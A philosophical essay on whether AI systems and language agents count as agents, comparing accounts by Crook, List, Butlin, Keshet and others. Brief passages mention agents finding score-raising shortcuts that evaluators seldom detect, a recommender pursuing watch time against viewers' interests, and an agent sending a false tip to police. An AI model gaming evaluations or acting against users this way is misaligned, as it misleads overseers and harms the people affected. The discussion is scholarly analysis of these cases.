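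The profile doesn't rank two systems when each is ahead on a different dimension. Suppose a hospital has to choose one of two systems to reorder medicines overnight, and one plans further ahead while the other learns more from its mistakes. The hospital has to decide how much each dimension matters, and someone asking about moral status would weigh them quite differently. If scores on the five dimensions were unrelated and never tied, one system would be ahead on all five only 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16 of the time, or about 6%. The real figure is probably higher because abilities tend to go together, but many pairs will still have no ranking.

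The choice of dimensions also matters. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, uses eight, including embodiment and the coordination of a system's parts. He treats learning as a separate dimension, whereas Dung makes it part of autonomy. A system that learns a lot but acts only when prompted therefore looks more lopsided on Crook's profile than on Dung's.

Crook's main example shows why a lopsided profile can be worth knowing about. A program learns to recommend videos that keep people watching for as long as possible. It pursues this goal very effectively, and its parts work closely together because one training process shaped them all. But it has no body, can't reflect on its goals, and acts only when somebody opens the page. Crook argues that people recognise agents largely by their bodies, by movement that they start themselves and by consistency over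 time. Viewers therefore don't notice that the program is pursuing a goal that conflicts with their own interests, such as going to bed. The verdict that this program isn't an agent might be defensible, but it wouldn't warn viewers of that conflict.

### What the scales measure

Crook describes his scores as rough estimates, but other researchers have tried to measure such dimensions properly. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, collect existing measures of what they call *agenticness* and sort them under five headings: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time.

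One measure of interaction with the environment scores a robot on how directly it reaches a goal. For each successful trip, the score is the shortest route's length divided by the length of the robot's route. A robot that travels 20 metres to a goal 10 metres away scores 0.5, and one that never arrives scores 0. Another measure gives an agent 1 point for making the best use of a tool, −1 for misusing one and −0.5 for overlooking a better one, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. With ten opportunities, seven good uses, one misuse and two oversights, the agent scores (7 − 1 − 2 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.5.

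These scores measure how closely a system's performance matches the right answer to a task, such as the shortest route or the correct command. They are useful for judging how well the system did the task, but a simple script that looks up the shortest route in a table would score a perfect 1 for navigation. Lassiter and Bent note that agents often find shortcuts that raise their scores, and that evaluators seldom detect these shortcuts.

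To check a scale of agency, we would need systems that we already have reason to think differ in agency. The rats in the devaluation experiments would be a good model. Before the food lost its value, the overtrained rats pressed the lever at least as well as the others, but only the others were pressing it for the sake of the food. Measuring how well the rats pressed the lever could not reveal this difference. A good scale should be able to separate two machines that differ in the same way.

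### The five systems compared

In the table below, "established" means the system's design or an experiment gives a clear yes or no. "Disputed" means people who know the evidence still disagree, and "untested" means an experiment could answer the question but we lack direct results.

| System | Deflationary criterion | Causal autonomy | Decoupled beliefs | Decoupled goals | Coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
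| Thermostat | Disputed: a goal fits its behaviour but adds nothing to a simple rule | Established: almost none, since the present reading settles what it does | Established: no, it keeps no record of the room | Established: no, its setting has only one way of working | Established: yes, but only because nothing in it can conflict |
| Model-free player | Established: yes, at least while it is learning | Established: some, and the amount varies with the task | Established: no, it doesn't store what a move leads to | Established: no, it stores scores for moves and not outcomes to aim for | Established: yes once trained, because one reward shapes every score |
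| Planner with a learned model | Established: yes | Established: yes, since a change to its model changes its moves | Established: yes | Established: yes | Established: yes, because it rates every outcome on one scale |
| Language model answering one prompt | Disputed | Disputed: it depends on whether the model's own text counts as input | Disputed: it represents facts, but these may not guide action | Disputed: it can plan a rhyme, but the plan lasts only for a line | Untested |
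| Language agent | Established: yes | Disputed: it depends on whether the notes file is inside the system | Disputed: its notes can guide many actions, but models sometimes ignore stored text | Untested without reminders of the task | Untested for goals that compete over days |

Most entries for the thermostat and the two game players are established because engineers know what these systems store and how they use it. The disputes mostly concern the two language systems, whose boundaries are unclear and whose networks nobody can fully interpret. Perrier and Bennett, who call their view somewhat contrarian, hold that language agents struggle to meet any criterion of agency. The entry under the deflationary criterion counts against their view, since a language agent that finishes a day's programming is much easier to predict if we assume it is trying to finish.

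The planner meets the criterion in every column, but many people would still hesitate to say that a chess program does things in the way a woman waving to a friend does. They can read the code, so their hesitation can't be about how the program works. They must be applying a further standard, such as having a life that can go well or badly, or being answerable for what one does.

The thermostat's entry for coherence shows that coherence alone is weak evidence of agency. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, calls mechanisms for coherence characteristic of agents, and the thermostat has none. The language agent would be fairly easy to test. The owner could tell it to keep the site fast and the costs low, leave it alone for two weeks while traffic stays steady, and count how often it undoes its earlier decisions without having learned anything new. If it rents and cancels the same servers six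 times, it has no mechanism balancing the two goals.

### Arguments that language systems are agents

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) gives three conditions for free will. The system must be an intentional agent, meaning that it acts towards goals because of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternatives to choose from. And its beliefs, desires or intentions must make the difference to what it does. Only the first condition is required for being an agent, and List thinks we have good reason to regard many AI systems as meeting it.

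List's argument begins with Dennett's intentional stance. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as having them, and no further fact is needed. List instead takes this predictive success as evidence that the system is an agent, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. This makes his view easier to accept for people who think that beliefs are real internal states. But the evidence can mislead, as when someone with a licence drives badly, so List could be wrong about a particular system.

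Critics object that language models can't have stable beliefs because they give inconsistent answers to different users. List replies with Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that a model that learned only to predict text may have formed beliefs along the way, because an accurate picture of the world makes text easier to predict. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that reliably encode places and times. List and these critics disagree about the facts, and more experiments of this kind could bring them closer to agreement.

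Other critics say that a program is just an algorithm, even if other descriptions of it are useful. List answers that a person is also just a lot of cells exchanging signals. We can describe both programs and people at more than one level, and a correct account of the cells doesn't make it false that someone voted for a party because she liked its policies.

His condition about control is close to causal autonomy. When someone raises her arm to vote in a committee, her intention made the difference if she wouldn't have raised her arm without it, and would still have raised it with the same intention in slightly different circumstances. We could test the website agent's note similarly, by deleting it in some runs and changing irrelevant details in others. Block's look-up machine would probably fail, since its replies depend on the exact words typed so far, not on any intention.

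List also argues that engineers should want machines with stable beliefs and goals because their decisions would be easier to understand. That is a good reason to build such machines, but it isn't evidence that we already have them. List doesn't claim that any current system has free will.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini try to avoid depending on any one theory of the mind by asking what several leading theories of belief and desire each imply about language agents. Their example is a character in Smallville whose description includes the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil report that she invited nine of the other characters, and that three of those nine invited others.

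According to *dispositionalism*, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The character seems to have such a disposition. According to *interpretationism*, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that they make sense of, and the party is the main thing her many conversations have in common. *Representationalism* requires internal states that have a meaning and cause behaviour. According to Sorbonne Université's slides, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that the sentences in the character's memory are such states, so she thinks in English.

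The theories that give a different answer require feeling as well as behaviour. If desiring something involves being disposed to feel pleasure at the thought of it, a character who feels nothing has no desires. Eric Schwitzgebel's theory of belief includes dispositions to have certain experiences, so on his view such a character would at most be a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's disagreement with people who hold these theories is about the standard for having beliefs and desires.

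The agreement among the remaining theories is weaker evidence than it seems. The criteria of dispositionalism and interpretationism both concern how a system is disposed to behave, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that the two theories are close. A system that meets one theory's criteria will nearly always meet the other's, so their agreement shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence.

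Representationalism does require something more. The character passes only if the sentences her designers put in a file and called beliefs function as beliefs. The evidence that they do is mixed. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil report that the Smallville characters sometimes retrieved the wrong memory, remembered only part of an event, or embellished what they knew with facts from the language model's training. The researchers who built the town compared the characters to animated Disney figures and said that their behaviour did not imply genuine agency. HKU Bulletin's *Does AI Have a Mind?*, a profile of Goldstein by his university, reports that he is unsure whether today's AI has beliefs and desires of its own.

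Luciano Floridi argues that language models have agency but not intelligence. He claims that engineers have separated acting successfully from any need to "understand, reflect, consider or grasp anything" (quoted in van Lier, *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*). On this view, a chatbot can write a usable letter of complaint without knowing what a complaint is.

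van Lier objects that the chatbot doesn't write the letter alone. The user chooses the prompt, reads the result and decides what to correct. On her view, the agent that writes the letter is a partnership between a person and a machine, and the person in it certainly understands what a complaint is. This is a disagreement about the boundary. Floridi counts only the model as the system, while van Lier includes the user. Her objection made good sense for the chatbots of 2023, when a person read nearly everything they wrote. It has much less force against an agent that restarts a server at three in the morning while its owner is asleep.

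She also complains that Floridi's notion of an agent is too broad to be informative. This is true of the first definition in Floridi and Sanders's 2004 paper, which counts anything that initiates a change in its environment as an agent. They accept that in this sense a man is no different from an earthquake. But they go on to require that an agent be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. An earthquake doesn't learn new rules of behaviour, so the complaint hardly applies to the full account.

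### Arguments that they are not

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, also find Floridi's notion too liberal. They say that reaching for a bicycle is an action but being blown towards it by the wind is not, even if the person ends up in the same place. They accept that if the mind is a system for processing representations, it is hard to deny that language models are agents. But they reject that view of the mind and judge language models by the enactive conditions, under which an agent must maintain itself, follow its own norms, and be the source of its interactions with the world.

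A language model doesn't maintain itself, and Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard even to say what would count as the individual. It might be the network's fixed operations, the text passing through them, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it runs. The model also has no norms of its own, since engineers chose the error measure used to train it.

They allow that the model comes partway to being the source of what it does. A bare model's output follows from whatever prompt it receives. They compare the bare model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. But in a language agent, the model's output becomes part of its later input, so it can influence what it does next.

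Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model an *interlocutor automaton*, a kind of library that can hold a conversation. People wrote its training text for their own purposes, and other people's ratings shaped its answers. Its output therefore has the structure of purposeful action, although nothing in the model cares whether it succeeds.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue partly from the claim that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to look. This evidence is now weak, because AI systems finish long programming jobs in which they have to find and fix their own errors. The main argument still holds, because someone else decided what counts as an error. List could agree with Barandiaran and Almendros about everything such a system did and still disagree about whether it was an agent, because their dispute is about the standard for agency.

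The enactive standard doesn't permanently rule out machines. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that an individual can consist of habits that sustain one another, not only of chemical processes. A language agent that wrote notes about how it works, then followed and revised them, might develop something like habits. But it would also need to have something at stake in keeping those habits, and at present, if the owner deletes the notes, the agent just works differently afterwards.

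Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, starts from moral responsibility. A person who deceives a friend is responsible for it in a way that a person who hurts a friend while having an epileptic seizure is not. Keshet explains the difference by *commitment*. A responsible agent has states that mean something to the agent itself, and it can regard its actions as its own and answer for them. Keshet argues that language models lack both, so responsibility stays with the people who design, deploy and use them.

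Keshet's title refers to the random draw the software usually makes from the network's probabilities to pick each piece of text. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers. Keshet argues that randomness doesn't make anyone the author of anything, even though the varying answers may look like free choice.

He is right about that, and the device that tossed a coin to choose a button scored zero for causal autonomy for much the same reason. But the case for machine agency doesn't depend on the random draw. Suppose the website agent works out that tonight's backup will use up the memory, and the network then gives the command "restart" a probability of 0.97. If the software skipped the draw and always took the most likely command, the agent would behave in almost the same way. If the agent made a choice, it happened in the process that raised the probability to 0.97.

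Keshet's deeper argument is about meaning. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned, but a person who thinks she sees a dog when there is none is mistaken. Her thought is about a dog for her, whereas the thermometer's reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet argues that language models are like the thermometer, because they learned statistical relations between pieces of text and never had to connect that text with the world.

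Part of this dispute is factual. Keshet describes training as the prediction of text that people wrote, during which the model never works from its own output. That is true only of the early stages. In later stages, which Barandiaran and Almendros describe, a model writes its own answers or chains of reasoning and receives rewards for the good ones. The model therefore learns from the results of what it writes, though this doesn't prove that its states mean anything to it.

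Keshet also accepts that an agent can be free even if all its actions have prior causes, provided that it responds to reasons, but he denies that language models do. We can test at least some of this. If someone swaps "Frankfurt" and "Dublin" in the website agent's notes and it then sends visitors to the other city, it is responding to what counts in favour of that city. Keshet would answer that the agent must also recognise the consideration as a reason and stand by its decision. He points out that a model may say in one conversation that people should keep their promises and in another justify breaking one, yet be unable to reconcile the two answers. An investigator could show a language agent both answers, ask it to settle on one, and check whether it keeps to that answer a week later.

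Machines might still act even if none of them passed that test. The cat pushed the mugs off the table, though it isn't morally responsible for breaking them. Keshet's standard is for responsibility, so a language agent could fail it and still be a simpler kind of agent. His conclusion conflicts much more directly with List's account of free will, which doesn't require a system to regard its actions as its own.

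### A "not yet" from 2024

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil use their threshold to reach a verdict that has a date on it. For them, an agent is something that things can be *up to*. What it does depends on what it, as an individual, has been through. Three factors shape its actions and goals, and its actions and goals shape them in turn. One is its *accessible history*, meaning what it has learned and achieved and can still draw on. Another is its *adaptive repertoire*, the things it is able to do, which it can extend. The remaining factor is its environment.

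An agent also develops new goals while it pursues the ones it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey looking for food learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone, and then starts trying to open every hard object it finds. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think single-celled organisms fall below this threshold, because the way such an organism responds depends on its kind and not on its individual history.

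In 2024, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil knew of two systems that each had part of what an agent needs. The Smallville characters had a history that shaped their plans, and the two researchers were willing to regard them as agents inside the simulation. But Smallville was a closed world in which the designers had fixed the effects of every possible action. Coscientist, a program built around the language model GPT-4, could design chemical experiments and run them in a real laboratory, but it had a fixed set of four tools and forgot everything after each experiment. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that language models were not agents yet, but that a combination of the two designs might be. They thought such systems might exist by the time their paper came out.

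Later systems have each of the missing elements.

| What was missing in 2024 | Later systems |
| --- | --- |
| A history that carries over from one task to the next | Agents save notes and use them in later sessions, though not reliably |
| A repertoire that the system can extend | Agents that write and run programs can make themselves new tools |
| An open environment | Agents act on live websites, as the false tip to the Philadelphia police showed |
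| New goals | Szeider's agents invented projects and pursued them over several cycles, but their instructions told them to choose something |

A single agent with saved notes, internet access and permission to run its own programs would have most of this at once. The "not yet" therefore probably no longer applies, on its own terms, to the best-equipped agents, because the disagreement was about facts that have since changed.

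The remaining doubt is whether an agent's individual history much affects how it behaves. In Szeider's experiment, some models did the same sort of thing in every run, so those agents behaved according to their kind, as van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say single cells do. But the runs were short, so the agents had hardly any individual history. A fairer test would give two copies of one agent different work for several months and then set them the same open-ended task. If they approached it differently, and swapping their notes also swapped their approaches, the difference would come from their histories.

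### Agents without desires

Butlin accepts that some language systems are agents but doubts that they want anything. According to Sorbonne Université's slides, he tests four kinds of system against his criterion of agency, which is sensitivity to instrumental value. A chatbot trained only to predict text is a borderline case. One also trained with rewards qualifies, though its training rewarded single answers rather than whole conversations. The Smallville characters qualify because their memories, reflections and explicit goals help them learn which actions serve those goals. The clearest case is Reflexion, which stores advice from earlier attempts.

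Butlin also agrees with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that language agents represent their goals. He thinks these agents are closer to having desires in that respect than many animals are. But he disagrees about whether representing a goal and acting on it is enough for a desire.

His reason comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn. Radioman has an internal state that makes him turn on any radio he finds switched off. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and he sees nothing good about radios being on. The state works together with his beliefs, so if he thinks there is a silent radio in the kitchen, he goes there to turn it on. But the state is unconnected to anything else he cares about. Most people feel that Radioman has no reason to turn on the radios, and that his life goes no better when he succeeds. If so, a state can combine with beliefs to produce action without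 being a desire in the sense that matters morally.

Butlin therefore adds two conditions. First, the system must use the state in *practical reasoning*, a process whose function is to find actions that serve the system's objectives. Language models are first trained to predict the next piece of text. When the website agent writes "I should restart the server before the backup", the network may be working out what will keep the site running, or it may be predicting what a competent engineer would write. Butlin regards which of these is happening as an open empirical question.

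He also requires that desires form and change through processes that tend to make them fit together. In people, the same feelings of reward underlie many different desires, and frustration leads us to give up some that conflict. Activities create new desires and let old ones fade, and we endorse some desires on reflection and suppress others. The Smallville characters have no such processes. Their designers wrote their goals, and the characters reflect on their memories without revising those goals.

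The obvious reply is that these conditions are typical of human desires but not necessary for desire. A newborn baby wants milk before she can fit that desire together with others. A man who takes up sailing on a whim and neglects everything else for it may have a badly integrated desire, but he still wants to sail. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can also distinguish a language agent from Radioman without Butlin's conditions. They separate *genuine attraction* from mere compulsion, and argue that a language agent's goals involve attraction because the agent works out how to achieve them as part of broader objectives.

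The reply succeeds against the condition about how desires come about, at least if we treat that condition as a strict requirement. Radioman's urge seems wrong mainly because it is cut off from everything else he values now, and its history matters much less. He would be just as odd if he had acquired the urge through a long process of reward and frustration but still saw no point in it. The requirement of practical reasoning is harder to dismiss. A system that only predicted what someone with a goal would write would be describing a desire without necessarily having it, as novelists do when they write about their characters' desires.

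Butlin and his opponents therefore disagree mainly about the standard for desire, though their dispute also depends on an unsettled question about what the network learned to do. They hardly disagree about the boundary, but moving it might change the result. A designer supplied the goals in a Smallville character's description, and the website agent's owner gave it its task. A network's own dispositions, such as GPT-OSS-20B's pull towards useless keys, came from training. Where that training used rewards, it shaped many dispositions together, a little like the common source of reward that Butlin finds behind human desires. Those dispositions may be a better place to start looking for a language agent's desires than the list of goals in its files.
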